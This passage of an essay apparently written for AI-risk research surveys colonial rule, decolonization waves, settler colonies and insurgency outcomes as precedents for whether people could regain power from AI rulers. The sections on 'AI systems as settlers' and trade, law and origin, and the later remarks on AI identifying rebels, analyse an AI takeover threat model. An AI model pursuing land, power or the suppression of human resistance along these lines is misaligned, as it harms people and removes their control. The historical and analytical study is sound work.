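The median length of rule depends most on the start dates. Conquerors often held a port or a capital long before they controlled the country around it. *Identifying Cases of Colonial Wars*, a list of 186 colonial wars between 1815 and 2003, includes a Dutch war in Java that ended in 1830, a French war in Algeria that ended in 1847 and a Portuguese war in Angola that ended in 1910. If we count from those dates, and from 1572 in Peru and 1818 in India, when victory over the Marathas made Britain the dominant power there, the median falls by half, to 130 years.

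The share of reversals depends on who counts as the conquered people. India's army took Goa before Goans had freed themselves, but many Goans considered themselves Indian, and Goans became Indian citizens who could vote. Persia had claimed authority over Hormuz before the Portuguese came. In Mexico and Peru, people of Indigenous and mixed descent fought on both sides in the wars of independence, but families of Spanish descent largely controlled the new governments.

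A stricter test would require ordinary people to gain a lasting say in government, and only India passes it. The Ming emperors who replaced the Mongols were Chinese, but they gave peasants no such say. Algeria, Angola and Vietnam became one-party states, elected governments in Indonesia and the Congo did not last, and generals soon dominated the Chinese republic.

*What Were the Political Effects of Decolonization?* (Lee and Paine, 2017) found a modest average gain in democracy among colonies that became independent from Western European powers between 1945 and 1989. On a scale from 0 to 1, the colonies' average score rose from 0.151 five years before independence to 0.295 at independence, then slipped to 0.276 over the next ten years. The paper found no consistent change in internal war, government revenue or income.

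The looser standard is probably the right one for AI rule. If a human dictator overthrew an AI government, people in general might not be much freer, but humans would be in charge again and could later overthrow the dictator.

The last row of the table shows how easily the choice of unit can change the result. France gave up fourteen African colonies in 1960. They meet the rule for inclusion about as well as the Congo does, and adding them raises the share of reversals to 69%. But the same government in Paris released them all within a single year, so they were not fourteen separate tests of whether foreign rule can last. Leaving out the Congo and Vietnam, on the ground that Europe's lead in weapons was no longer modest by the 1880s, lowers the share to 38%.

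### A larger dataset

*Introducing COLDAT* (Becker 2019) combines four earlier sources into the Colonial Dates Dataset (COLDAT), which records when European powers colonised and left today's countries. It covers eight powers and 165 colonisations, counting a country once for each power that ruled it. The sources often disagree. They date the end of British rule in Canada anywhere from 1866 to 1919, and the start of Portuguese rule in Mozambique from 1505 to 1885. Becker therefore provides two versions, one using the average of the sources' dates and the other using the latest. British rule in India begins in 1803 in the first version and 1857 in the second.

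With the latest dates, the median colonisation lasted about 80 years, less than a third of the figure for the eighteen conquests. More than half of the 165 colonisations began after 1880, and few of those lasted beyond the 1970s.

We can't use COLDAT to work out what share of conquests were reversed. As Our World in Data notes, it covers only overseas colonies and only countries that are independent today, so a people that never regained its independence has no entry of its own. It also counts a colony as ended when the European power left, even if another foreign power took over. All twelve German colonies in the data ended between 1914 and 1922, and other powers took over all of them. In the data, Portuguese rule in East Timor ends in 1975, the year Indonesia invaded and began an occupation that lasted until 1999.

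### Why the endings came in waves

The dataset is much better evidence about timing. By the latest dates, 97 of the 165 colonisations ended between 1945 and 1984, 45 of them in the 1960s. Another 28 ended between 1783 and 1829, including nearly all of Spain's mainland American empire. So about three-quarters of the endings fell within two periods totalling 87 years, out of more than five centuries of colonial rule.

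Eight of the eighteen conquests were reversed, six of them between 1947 and 1975. Jansen and Osterhammel's *Decolonization* (2017) also places the decisive phase of decolonization in the three decades after the Second World War.

Between the two waves of decolonization, European states took most of Africa and much of Southeast Asia and the Pacific, so the waves were not stages in a steady retreat. *Decolonizations, Colonizations, and More Decolonizations* (2022) argues against treating them as a single story, and points out that national sovereignty was only one of the outcomes people fought over in each.

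The sociologist David Strang studied the timing of colonial independence with event-history analysis, a method medical researchers also use to study survival. For each year, the researcher calculates what fraction of the remaining colonies became independent. If 2 out of 50 colonies become independent in a year, the rate is 4%. At a steady 4%, half the colonies would be independent in about 17 years, whereas at 0.1% it would take almost 700. Unlike an average of completed reigns, this method includes colonies that are not yet independent, because each year they remain under foreign rule is evidence that the rate is low.

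A model can then estimate how the rate changes with a colony's circumstances. A common version multiplies a baseline rate by *e*^(*βx*), where *x* is one of those circumstances, such as whether the home country is a democracy (1 if it is, 0 if not), and *β* is estimated from the data. If *β* were 0.7, colonies of democracies would be about twice as likely as others to become independent in any given year. The model estimates only a yearly chance, so it doesn't show that any particular colony was bound to become independent, or when.

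Strang (1991), in *Global Patterns of Decolonization, 1500-1987*, compared the rate at which colonies became independent across historical periods and colony ages, at first without assuming a formula for the rate. The rate varied greatly between periods but hardly at all with age. A colony under foreign rule for three centuries was about as likely to become independent in the next year as one under it for fifty years.

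This flat rate counts against an old theory that colonies, like fruit, drop away when they are ripe. It also gives no support to the opposite idea, that rulers become harder to remove the longer they stay. But the rate could also be flat because both effects exist and cancel out. Weakly held colonies may also leave early, so that the oldest remaining colonies are those that were hardest to free from the start. This would hide any tendency for individual colonies to become more likely to leave as they age.

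Strang concludes that the causes of decolonization lay mainly outside the colonies, and names three: a dominant world power, the rise of anticolonial ideas, and the spread of independence from one colony to another. Strang's encyclopedia article *Imperialism, Colonialism, and Decolonization* gives the example of Africa, where thirty-three colonies became independent between 1957 and 1966.

If this is right, how long a colonial domination lasted mostly depended on how long before the next wave of independence it began. Portugal ruled Angola for 399 years and Belgium ruled the Congo for 75, but the two colonies became independent within fifteen years of each other. A median of 268 years, or 130, or 80, is therefore a poor forecast of how long any new kind of ruler would last. It would be more useful to know whether something like the wave of the 1950s and 1960s could end that ruler's control.

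Waves of decolonisation also reduce the independent evidence. Six Portuguese colonies became independent in 1974 and 1975, after one coup in Lisbon. COLDAT's 165 colonisations involve only eight colonial powers, and most of the endings were in the British, French and Spanish empires, so they are much less informative than 165 unconnected cases would be.

Strang reports that few colonies were recolonised or annexed after becoming independent. Another of Strang's papers, *Anomaly and commonplace in European political expansion*, found that states that Western countries recognised as sovereign were much less likely to be colonised than unrecognised states, and much less likely to merge or dissolve than colonies. The reversals of the twentieth century therefore look durable, at least under an international system that protects recognised states.

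### Home countries and settlers

Strang's event-history studies of colonies since 1870, published from 1990 onward, also indicate that colonies gained independence more readily where the home country had extended citizenship to more of its own people. In *British and French political institutions and the patterning of decolonization* (1994), Strang explains that such states would not make colonised people full citizens, but also found it distasteful to crush movements that demanded the rights their own citizens had.

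A 1992 paper by Strang, *The Inner Incompatibility of Empire and Nation*, divides colonial empires by their source of authority. Britain, France and the United States claimed to govern in the name of the people, and their empires ended because colonial practice conflicted with that claim. Spain and Portugal based their empires on dynastic authority and lost them to outside pressure.

This fits Mexico and Peru, which broke away after Napoleon invaded Spain and removed its king. It fits Portugal's African colonies less well. Portugal had been a republic since 1910 and a dictatorship for most of that time. The officers who overthrew the government in 1974 were largely reacting to the colonial wars they had been fighting.

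Democracies did not always give up their colonies peacefully either. France fought long wars in Vietnam and Algeria. Strang attributes part of the difference between the two largest empires to their structure. Britain governed through local authorities and could give up control gradually, whereas France aimed to absorb its colonies into a single republic and resisted their independence more firmly.

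Wars of independence were less common than the table of eighteen conquests suggests. Strang lists Indochina, Indonesia, Algeria and Angola as places where people fought protracted wars for independence in the twentieth century. All four are in the table, which shows how choosing famous cases can mislead. Most colonies in that century became independent with little or no organised violence, and in much of Africa the imperial powers left at the first sign of popular opposition.

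Settlers had opposite effects in the two waves. In the Americas, the people who demanded independence were mostly settlers' descendants, and they kept power after winning it. The main exception was Haiti, where enslaved people overthrew the planters. After 1945, settlers were usually a minority who expected independence to end their privileges, so they fought to keep the home country in charge.

*Mass Franchise Expansion after 1945* (Lee and Paine 2024) finds that most colonies of democracies quickly gained wider voting rights and more powerful legislatures, and that this tended to happen sooner under left-wing governments, which had weaker ties to the colonial project. White settler elites and the rulers of authoritarian home countries resisted these changes, and the people they shut out rebelled. There were long wars in Algeria, which had a settler elite, and in Angola, which had both a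 settler elite and an authoritarian home country.

A large settler population, then, did not make it easier for the conquered people to regain power in either wave. The outcome depended on whether the people with a say in the decision expected to lose much by giving up control. A British voter in 1960 would hardly have noticed the loss of Nigeria, but a French farmer in Algeria stood to lose a home and a livelihood.

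### Lifetimes under foreign rule

The eight reversals came after a median of 161 years of foreign rule, or 106 years if the later start dates are used. At 25 years per generation, that is about four to six generations. According to Lee and Paine, Western European empires ruled most of the world's population for considerable parts of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, so foreign rule was common.

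About 900 million people died in India during the 129 years of British supremacy, from 1818 to 1947, without seeing it end. This estimate is probably low. It holds the population at its 1818 level of roughly 200 million, although it had almost doubled by 1947, and it assumes 35 deaths a year per thousand people, which is probably below the true rate.

Many had tried to end foreign rule sooner. *Identifying Cases of Colonial Wars* lists four uprisings and wars in Algeria between 1839 and 1945, all of which France won, before the war that began in 1954. The first ended when the resistance leader Abd el-Kader surrendered in December 1847, 114 years before Algeria became independent.

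## Which conquered peoples never regained power?

The comparison of eighteen conquests above excludes settler colonies, where settlers wanted the land and came to outnumber or displace the people already there. Most peoples who lost their land to settlers have never regained power.

Nearly all colonial rulers took some labour and some land, but the balance between the two mattered a great deal. The Spaniards in Peru wanted silver and needed Andean villagers to mine it, so they lost labour whenever a villager died. A sheep farmer in New South Wales in 1830 wanted grass, and the people who lived on it were in the way. *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (Wolfe, 2006) describes a "logic of elimination" in settler colonies, which dissolve the existing societies and build a new one on their land. Wolfe distinguishes this logic from genocide, although it has often led to genocide.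 Settlers can also end a society by removing its people or absorbing them into the new one.

### Australia, the United States and New Zealand

| Country | Indigenous population before settlement | Lowest point | Recent figure | Share of population now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | About 2.5 million (1788), very uncertain | About 80,000 (1930) | 984,000 (2021) | 3.8% |
| United States | 0.7 to 5 million (around 1500) | 237,000 (1900) | 3.7 million (2020) | 1.1% |
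| New Zealand | About 100,000 (1769) | About 42,000 (1896) | 890,000 (2023) | 18% |

The recent Australian figure comes from the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Estimates of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Australians* (2023). Nobody counted the population before the British arrived in 1788. Older estimates listed by the Bureau run from 300,000 to over a million, and many rest on observations of a population that disease had already reduced. Williams, Tobler and colleagues (2024), in *Large size of the Australian Indigenous population prior to its massive decline*, instead combined estimates based on radiocarbon dates, genetic data and the number of people the land could feed. They got a median of 2.51 million (75% interval 1.13 to 4.41 million).

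If the median is right, the Indigenous population halved about every 19 years until 1861. Australia's total population, including settlers, fell to a low of about 570,000 around 1836, and settlers became the majority around 1847. Even if the starting figure is far too high, the outcome would be similar, since a fall from 300,000 to 80,000 is still a loss of almost three-quarters.

Disease caused much of this. In July 2026, James Cook University's *Modelling reveals Sydney’s 1789 smallpox outbreak killed as many as 220,000* reported that the first epidemic had lasting effects on how people resisted colonisation. Settlers also killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps more than 100,000, according to studies that Williams and colleagues cite, and the courts rarely punished them.

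Estimates for what is now the United States vary even more. *Trends Among American Indians in the United States* (Thornton 2001) lists figures from 720,000 to 5 million, the highest being Thornton's own. Smith (2019) puts the number at about 600,000 in 1800, when the census counted 5.3 million other people. Thornton has also argued that disease alone does not explain the decline. Removal, war and the loss of food sources killed people and lowered the birth rate, and epidemics did more damage to people who had already lost their land.

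*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) compared the historical and present lands of tribes in the contiguous United States. The tribes lost 98.9% of their land if land used by several tribes is counted once for each of them, and 93.9% if it is counted only once. About 42% of the tribes now have no recognised land. The study credited each tribe with every county in which it had any territory, which could exaggerate the loss, though gaps in the records probably understate it. Tribes that the government moved went an average of 239 kilometres, to land less likely to have oil or gas beneath it.

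New Zealand is the best test of what happens when a conquered people is nearly as strong as its conqueror. When many Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Britain in 1840, Māori had owned muskets for decades and there were only about 2,000 settlers. By 1858 settlers outnumbered Māori by 59,000 to 56,000. In the wars of the 1860s Māori built earthworks that withstood heavy artillery, and at Gate Pā in 1864 they beat a much larger British force. The government nevertheless confiscated more than a million hectares and brought in more settlers. Māori could not replace their losses as fast as Britain could replace its own by ship.

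Once settlers were a majority, conquered peoples lost most of the usual ways to regain power. Rebels had to defeat the settlers as well as an army, and most settlers had no other home. Wider voting rights, which helped colonised majorities elsewhere, kept the settlers in power. Independence from Britain only removed a government that had sometimes restrained them. In 1763, Britain forbade its American colonists to settle west of the Appalachians, but that limit ended with American independence.

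Wolfe considered settler societies exceptionally "resistant to regime change", as quoted by the educational website Global Social Theory. His best-known line, that invasion is "a structure not an event", makes the same point. J. Kēhaulani Kauanui, who quotes the line in *A Structure, Not an Event* (2016), warns that scholars who write only about the settlers end up eliminating Indigenous peoples a second time. These peoples still exist and still contest the settlers' rule, but they no longer decide what happens to the country as a whole.

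### Independence for the settlers' descendants

Spanish America fell between the two types of colony. The Spaniards lived off Indigenous labour and tribute, and they never became a majority in Mexico or Peru. But many stayed, and their American-born descendants, the creoles, came to think of the country as theirs. Around 1810, about 18% of Mexico's six million people counted as Spanish, nearly all of them creoles, and about 60% counted as Indigenous.

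Creoles resented the officials whom Spain sent to govern them, but many were more afraid of the Indigenous and mixed majority. In 1780 Túpac Amaru II, who claimed descent from the last Inca ruler, led a revolt in the Andes that may have killed 100,000 people. It left Peru's creoles wary of rebellion for decades. In 1810 the priest Miguel Hidalgo raised a largely Indigenous and mixed army in Mexico, abolished tribute and ordered the return of village lands. Most wealthy creoles backed Spain against him. Mexico finally became independent in 1821 under Agustín de Iturbide, a creole officer who had spent years fighting the rebels and then allied with those who remained.

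Indigenous people gained legal equality on paper, and the forced labour drafts for the mines ended. But they lost some protections that had suited the Spanish crown. Spain had recognised communal village land, partly because villages with land could pay tribute, and in Mexico it had run a special court for Indigenous complaints. The new republics kept the tribute for as long as they needed the money. Peru abolished it in 1821, brought it back under another name in 1826 and collected it until 1854. Liberal governments then broke up communal land to create private owners, many of whom were large landowners. In Bolivia, Indigenous communities held roughly half the farmland in 1880 but less than a third by 1930.

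The Mapuche of southern Chile kept their independence from Spain for more than two centuries, then lost it between 1861 and 1883 to Spain's successor, the independent state of Chile. Chile wanted their land for wheat and settlers, and it had railways, repeating rifles and a government much closer than Madrid.

### Concessions and reversals

Some of these peoples have since recovered land, money and legal standing. We can judge whether these gains are concessions or a reversal of the conquest by asking whether the stronger side could have refused them and whether it could still take them back.

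In 1975 New Zealand set up the Waitangi Tribunal to hear Māori complaints about breaches of the treaty, and ten years later it let the tribunal consider claims going back to 1840. The settlements that followed have returned some land and made several tribes substantial investors. But in 1994 the government announced that it would spend at most NZ$1 billion on all historical claims, about 1% of one year's national output. Māori rejected the cap and the government later dropped it, but the government's ability to propose a total in advance suggests that it was not under much pressure. When a court ruled in 2003 that Māori could seek title to parts of the foreshore and seabed, Parliament passed a law the next year giving ownership to the state. Protests helped get that law replaced in 2011.

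Australia's High Court ruled in the 1992 Mabo case that Indigenous title to land could have survived the British takeover. Indigenous groups have since won rights over very large areas, mostly in remote regions. The ruling did not threaten the owners of houses or most farms, because Indigenous title does not survive where a government has granted the land outright. In 2023, about 60% of voters rejected a proposal for an Indigenous body that would only have advised Parliament.

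The United States shows that such concessions can be withdrawn. Congress stopped making treaties with tribes in 1871, and in 1934 it gave them the right to organise their own governments. Thornton reports that the government later terminated 61 tribes, meaning it stopped recognising them. President Nixon rejected termination, but since the 1970s unrecognised groups have had to prove to federal officials that they are tribes. A government that decides which tribes to recognise has not given up much power over them. An article in E-International Relations, drawing on Wolfe, describes a balance that shifts back and forth but in which settlers always keep some dominance.

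Bolivia's Indigenous majority has regained power by the definition used here, because it can put a government in office and vote it out, although this took more than 450 years. The other recoveries are concessions, though often valuable ones. A revolution in 1952 gave Bolivia's Indigenous people the vote, which most had been denied because they could not pass a literacy test. In 2005 voters elected Evo Morales, an Aymara leader of the coca growers' union, as president, and in 2009 they approved a constitution that recognised 36 Indigenous peoples' languages and their right to govern some of their own territory. Morales resigned in 2019 under pressure from the army after a disputed election. His party won again in 2020 and lost in 2025.

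### What separates the two groups

| Country | Incomers' share of the population | Did rulers need the conquered people's work? | Could the rulers go home? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1947 | Under 0.1% | Yes | Yes | Reversal |
| Algeria, 1962 | About 10% | Yes | Yes | Reversal |
| South Africa, 1994 | About 13% | Yes | Mostly no | Reversal |
| Bolivia, 2006 | Under 40%, including people of mixed descent | Yes | No | Reversal |
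| New Zealand, today | About 82% | Little | No | Concessions |
| Australia, today | About 96% | Little | No | Concessions |
| United States, today | About 99% | Little | No | Concessions |

Three conditions seem to matter: relative numbers, whether the rulers needed the conquered, and whether the rulers had a home country to withdraw to. Seven cases can't show how much each condition contributes, especially since the conditions tend to occur together. But they do suggest that the conquered can regain power even when the rulers have no home country to withdraw to. Most white South Africans had no other country to go to and resisted majority rule for decades, but they gave up power in 1994, and most stayed.

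Ireland gives some evidence that the number of settlers matters on its own. Britain had ruled the whole island for centuries, but Scottish and English settlers had concentrated in the north-east. When most of Ireland became self-governing in 1922, six northern counties stayed in the United Kingdom. About two-thirds of the people there were Protestants, largely descended from those settlers. Both parts of Ireland had the same ruler and were separated at the same time, and the border between them roughly followed where the settlers' descendants were a majority.

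The conquered people's numbers and the rulers' need for their labour are much harder to separate. History has few examples of a small ruling group that could do without the people it ruled, because such a group would have had to grow its own food. AI rulers might be the first large-scale example.

### AI systems as settlers

AI systems are more like settlers than colonial officials, because the chip factories, power stations and data centres they depend on need land, water and metals that people also use. A British official in India drew a salary and usually went home to retire, and there were never many more than 150,000 Britons in the country. AI systems can be copied, so their numbers would depend mainly on the supply of chips and electricity. New Zealand's settler population doubled about every four years between 1840 and 1858, and the number of AI systems could grow faster than that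 if people or robots kept building the hardware.

AI systems still need little land. The world's data centres used about 1.5% of all electricity in 2024, or about 47 gigawatts on average, mostly for purposes other than AI. Solar panels of ordinary efficiency covering all the land on Earth would generate roughly 100,000 times as much. Demand would reach that level after about 17 doublings, and panels on 1% of the land would be enough for the first ten. If demand doubled every five years, data centres would need that 1% in about fifty years and all the land in about 85. This is not a forecast, since nuclear power or solar panels in space would change the figures and growth might stop much sooner. But a population that keeps doubling can start with very little land and still crowd out its neighbours within a human lifetime.

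*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between human-level AI and colonialism. Carvalho, an Oxford economist, thinks earlier waves of automation may be a poor guide to AI and that the closest precedent is possibly the devastation of indigenous societies. The rulers in this scenario are a small human elite that controls AI, but most of the process could work the same way if AI systems ruled.

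Carvalho's argument begins with economic concentration. Governments competing with China exempt AI companies from ordinary rules on land, energy and data, and help finance them. The companies can then buy up land, power supplies and chip makers, and raise prices for customers who have come to depend on them. Carvalho calls this an "AI black hole". Early examples in the essay include Amazon's $650 million purchase of a nuclear-powered data centre. Carvalho also accepts that cheap AI that anyone could run would weaken this part of the argument.

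Next, the elite stops needing everyone else. Carvalho contrasts this with feudalism, in which a lord could be brutal to peasants but still depended on them for food. A family with enough robots could get its food, clothing and buildings without hiring anyone or selling anything. It would have no material interest in whether other people were healthy or educated, and the state would have few transactions to tax.

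The comparison with indigenous societies is mostly about a third process, in which people lose their abilities. If an AI system improves from beating half of all programmers to beating 85% of them, students have less reason to learn programming. The next group of programmers is then weaker, and the same system might beat 95% of them without any improvement. Firms respond by using more AI. Young people also learn skills and habits from working adults, so unemployment in one generation makes the next less capable. Carvalho compares this to colonised societies that lost land, children, rituals and role models. Many could then neither keep up their old way of life nor join the new one.

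This would make a reversal much less likely, because people who wanted power back would first have to relearn how to run things. But the evidence for this scenario is thin. Carvalho presents it as a tail risk and cites studies in which AI makes people more productive in customer support, medicine and software. Go players improved after studying the moves of the programs that beat them, and in 2023 a human beat a top program by exploiting its weaknesses. The historical parallel is also loose. Colonial governments confiscated land and took children by force, while in Carvalho's scenario people mostly stop learning because it no longer benefits them.

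### Would trade, law or origin protect people?

In North America, the fur trade gave Europeans a reason to keep Indigenous hunters in business for two centuries, but the farmers who came later wanted the land. AI systems, unlike settlers, develop inside human economies, and one hope is that AI rulers would gain more from trading with people than from displacing them. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, but the stronger party may still prefer theft. If an acre feeds a person whose work is worth $10 a day, and the same acre could power machines whose work is worth $1,000 a day, an AI ruler would do better to take the acre.

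Law might restrain AI systems. People already own the land, the power stations and the chips, and AI systems that relied on property law to settle their own disputes might hesitate to confiscate them. In Australia, by contrast, British law recognised no Indigenous title to begin with. But settlers could respect each other's property while taking Indigenous people's, and legal rights protected the Cherokee only while the government was willing to enforce them. In 1832 the United States Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. Six years later the army forced most of the Cherokee to leave, and thousands died.

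The argument from origin is harder to assess. People build AI systems, train them largely on human writing and try to give them goals that favour people, whereas nobody designed the settlers to care about Māori. Yet missionaries and officials in London did care, and they helped produce the treaty. By the mid-1860s, London had handed policy towards Māori to the settlers' own ministers, who wanted land. Similarly, good intentions at the start would help people only if the AI systems that later held power shared them.

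Two other differences favour people more clearly. Epidemics emptied much of the land that settlers took, and AI systems would bring no disease unless they made one. Māori also had no way to attack the British ports that sent the settlers reinforcements, whereas AI systems run on machines in human territory, and so far people build, power and repair those machines. But this protection could be temporary. Māori could probably have driven every settler out of New Zealand in 1840, but they had lost that ability twenty years later.

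## How often did armed revolts defeat stronger occupiers?

Armed revolt is the most direct way for a conquered people to regain power, but for most of the past two centuries it usually failed. Great powers won about 81% of their wars against insurgents before the First World War and about 40% afterwards. One prominent theory is that modern armies began to lose because they could no longer tell rebels from other people. AI rulers might avoid this problem, because AI systems might be very good at telling them apart.

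### Two centuries of insurgencies

Both figures come from *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), a study by the political scientists Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson of 286 insurgencies fought between 1800 and 2005. An insurgency is a prolonged armed struggle in which a non-state group fights a government or occupier, called the incumbent, and mostly avoids open battle.

Lyall and Wilson judged outcomes by what each side got, rather than by who won the battles. The incumbent wins if it destroys the rebels' organisation or the war ends without political concessions. The war is a draw if the incumbent has to grant some of the rebels' demands in a settlement, and the incumbent loses if it concedes all or nearly all of them. Because some wars were draws, rebels won fewer than three wars in five even after the incumbents' win rate fell to 40%.

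A win for the incumbent doesn't always mean its rule survived, either. Britain had crushed the Mau Mau rebellion in Kenya by the end of 1956, so these rules count it as the winner. But Kenya became independent in 1963, under a leader Britain had imprisoned for allegedly running the revolt.

Even a high rate of victory may not protect a ruler who has to fight repeatedly. If a great power has an 81% chance of winning each war, its chance of winning five in a row is 0.81⁵, or about 35%. Algerians lost four uprisings and wars against France before the one that began in 1954. The calculation is rough because the people who would have led the next revolt may die in each defeat, and a war the great power fails to win may end in a draw, without independence. But it suggests that the number of attempts a conquered people can make matters about as much as the odds of each one.

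### Did machines cost armies their information?

Guerrillas survive by looking like civilians. A soldier who meets ten farmers on a road can't tell which of them laid a mine the night before. This is called the identification problem. If the army can identify the rebel, it can arrest him and leave the other nine alone, which gives them a reason to stay out of the fight. Otherwise it must either punish all ten, which gives the nine a reason to join the rebels, or punish nobody.

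Lyall and Wilson argue that armies got worse at defeating insurgents when they acquired motor vehicles. A nineteenth-century army took much of its food and fodder from the villages it passed through, so its soldiers dealt with local people every day. A mechanised army brings its own fuel and spare parts, lives in large bases away from towns, and sees local people from inside vehicles. It therefore knows less about whom to target, even though it has much more firepower.

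To test this, they compared the outcomes of the wars with the number of soldiers per vehicle in the incumbent's army. Incumbents were more likely to lose if their armies were more mechanised, if they were foreign occupiers, or if their opponents had outside help, such as weapons or a refuge across the border. Rough terrain made no clear difference, although many people assume it favours guerrillas.

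These estimates are very uncertain because armies acquired vehicles in the same decades in which nationalism spread, voters in the home countries lost interest in empire, and the superpowers began to arm rebels. It is hard to separate how much of the decline each of these caused with any statistical model.

Lyall and Wilson therefore compared two American divisions that occupied neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 101st Airborne had few armoured vehicles, and its soldiers patrolled Mosul largely on foot. The 4th Infantry Division, one of the most mechanised in the army, relied more on raids and artillery and faced more violence. The difference in violence fits the theory, but the 4th Infantry's area included Saddam Hussein's home region, where more resistance was to be expected anyway.

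Later research has cast doubt on the theory. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines*, notes that some studies qualify it and that one, by Smith and Toronto, rejects it. If mechanised armies can't tell rebels from civilians, they should kill more civilians, but Mehrl found no clear relation between the number of armoured vehicles a government had and the number of civilians it killed in conflicts from 1989 to 2016. Rebels, however, killed more civilians when they faced a more mechanised army. Going from no armoured vehicles to nearly five per hundred soldiers was associated with an estimated 190 more killings of civilians by rebels a year in each conflict, or 590 in a version of the model that allowed for other differences between countries.

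Mehrl thinks that armour reduces the information an army gets but makes the army stronger in battle, and that the effects of these two changes on how it treats civilians roughly cancel out. That is possible, but we would also see a result of zero if armour had no effect on information at all.

American records fit the theory even less well. *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment*, published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, reports that American armoured units had lower rates of civilian casualties than units on foot or in lighter vehicles. A likely reason is that a crew behind armour can more safely wait a few seconds before shooting. If so, some of what looks like a failure to identify rebels is caused by fear, which would affect a robot much less.

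### Or did empires lose their political advantages?

MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, offers a different explanation for the same decline. Between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, the share of wars lost by colonial powers and other foreign incumbents rose from 16% to 57%. For governments fighting rebels in their own country, it rose only from 11% to 27%. If vehicles were the main cause, domestic governments that bought them should have suffered too. Their share of losses did more than double, but it rose by 16 percentage points, compared with 41 for foreign incumbents, which suggests that part of the decline was specific to foreign rulers.

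MacDonald thinks that guerrilla war itself changed little and that colonial powers lost four political advantages.

- **A permissive international system.** In the nineteenth century, European powers seldom armed rebels in each other's colonies, and in 1890 they agreed to restrict the sale of modern guns across much of Africa. Twentieth-century empires faced hostile superpowers.
- **Political will.** Governments at home had been prepared to go on paying for colonial wars until they won, but later publics were apathetic.
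- **Local intermediaries.** Members of the conquered population had served as soldiers, guides, tax collectors and allied chiefs. Later empires found fewer people willing to do this.
- **Choice of when to fight.** A colonial army could leave one ruler alone while it dealt with another, or wait for reinforcements. After Zulu forces destroyed a British column at Isandlwana in January 1879, Britain sent more troops and won the war by July. A government that claims to administer a whole country has to respond wherever rebels attack.

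The four are hard to measure, and they depend on each other. For example, a chief is less likely to side with an empire that looks ready to leave, and an empire with fewer local soldiers has to send more of its own, which tests voters' patience. Not all four disappeared in every case. France left Algeria even though, in the last years of the war, more Algerian Muslims were serving with the French forces than were fighting for independence.

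Both explanations involve information. Chiefs, clerks and local soldiers knew who belonged in a village and who had just arrived, so an empire that lost these intermediaries also lost much of its ability to identify rebels. On MacDonald's account, though, better information alone would have left most of the problems of twentieth-century empires unsolved.

### Strategy and time

A third explanation is that weaker sides learned to avoid the stronger side's strengths. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) studied wars since 1800 in which one side was at least five times as powerful as the other, measured by population and armed forces. He distinguishes direct strategies, which try to destroy the enemy's forces, from indirect strategies, which target the enemy's will to fight through guerrilla attacks or barbarism. He defines barbarism as the systematic violation of the laws of war,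 usually by attacking civilians.

The strong side won 76% of the wars in which both sides used the same kind of strategy, but the weak side won 63% of those in which the strategies differed. Wars with different strategies also lasted longer, an average of 4.9 years compared with 2.7. Arreguín-Toft thinks strong powers lose because of this delay, since they expect a quick victory and support for the war falls when it doesn't come.

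The pattern is real, but most of the weak side's victories came in wars where the theory predicts defeat. According to the French Ministry of Defence's (2013) summary of Arreguín-Toft's later book, the two sides used matching strategies in 151 wars and different strategies in only 22. The weak side won about 35 of the 151 wars with matching strategies. Because so few wars had different strategies, the weak side's true chance of winning such wars could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 80%.

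The theory also explains only a small part of the rise in victories by the weak side. The share of wars in which the two sides used different strategies rose from 6% in the first half of the nineteenth century to 22% after 1950. If the weak side's odds within each group of wars had stayed the same, this shift would have raised its rate of victory by about seven percentage points. The rate rose by more than forty, from about 12% to about 55%. Stalemates and unfinished wars count as failures by the strong side, which probably inflates the later figure, but a large rise due to other causes would still remain.

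Arreguín-Toft's main case is the American war in Vietnam, where the United States and its allies were about 53 times as powerful as North Vietnam. American forces won almost every large battle, so the North shifted more of its effort to guerrilla war in the South. There the Americans relied heavily on air strikes and artillery, which killed many civilians and slowly shifted the advantage to the guerrillas. The Marines also tried something closer to the nineteenth-century method, though only ever on a small scale. They put small platoons in villages to live and fight alongside local militia, and each platoon patrolled outward until it met the next platoon's area.

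### Guerrilla wars since 1945

Most guerrillas do not win, despite the 40% figure for great powers. Balcells and Kalyvas (2014), in *Does Warfare Matter*, studied 147 civil wars between 1944 and 2004, using a version of Lyall and Wilson's outcome codes. In irregular wars, where lightly armed guerrillas fight a conventional army, incumbents won 66%, rebels won 11% and 22% were draws. Rebels did better in conventional wars, where both sides have heavy weapons and fight along front lines. Most of these incumbents were governments in their own countries, so the result is consistent with MacDonald's finding that foreign rulers fared worse.

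Balcells and Kalyvas conclude that guerrilla war helps rebels start and sustain a rebellion more than it helps them win. The irregular wars lasted nine and a half years on average, nearly three times as long as the conventional ones. For people under foreign rule, lasting that long may be enough, because guerrillas who can't take the capital can still be fighting when something changes in the occupier's home country or elsewhere.

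Newer datasets are harder to compare with Lyall and Wilson's because they define victory more narrowly. *Civil War Outcomes and a Durable Peace* (2015), from the German research institute IDOS, counts 357 civil war endings between 1946 and 2012, of which only 35% were military victories for either side. The UCDP, a conflict data programme at Uppsala University, has a separate category for conflicts that fall below its threshold of deaths. If the rebels had gained nothing by then, Lyall and Wilson would count the same ending as a government win. Using UCDP records to extend the 81% and 40% series into the 2020s would therefore require recoding each war.

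Outsiders strongly influence how these wars end. Political Violence at a Glance's *How Civil Wars End* (2018) reports that most civil wars ended in outright defeat for one side during the Cold War and in a negotiated settlement after it. The article attributes this to changing ideas among foreign powers about how wars should end. In *Civil War Termination* (2013), Fearon and Laitin examined 30 randomly chosen conflicts and found that wars commonly end when a change in foreign intervention suddenly strengthens one side. Two major rebel victories of the 2020s fit this pattern. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021 as American troops were leaving, and Syrian rebels took Damascus in December 2024 when Russia and Iran were too busy elsewhere to save the government.

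### The Caucasus and Algeria

Two wars show how differently a revolt can end after the stronger side has worked out how to find the rebels.

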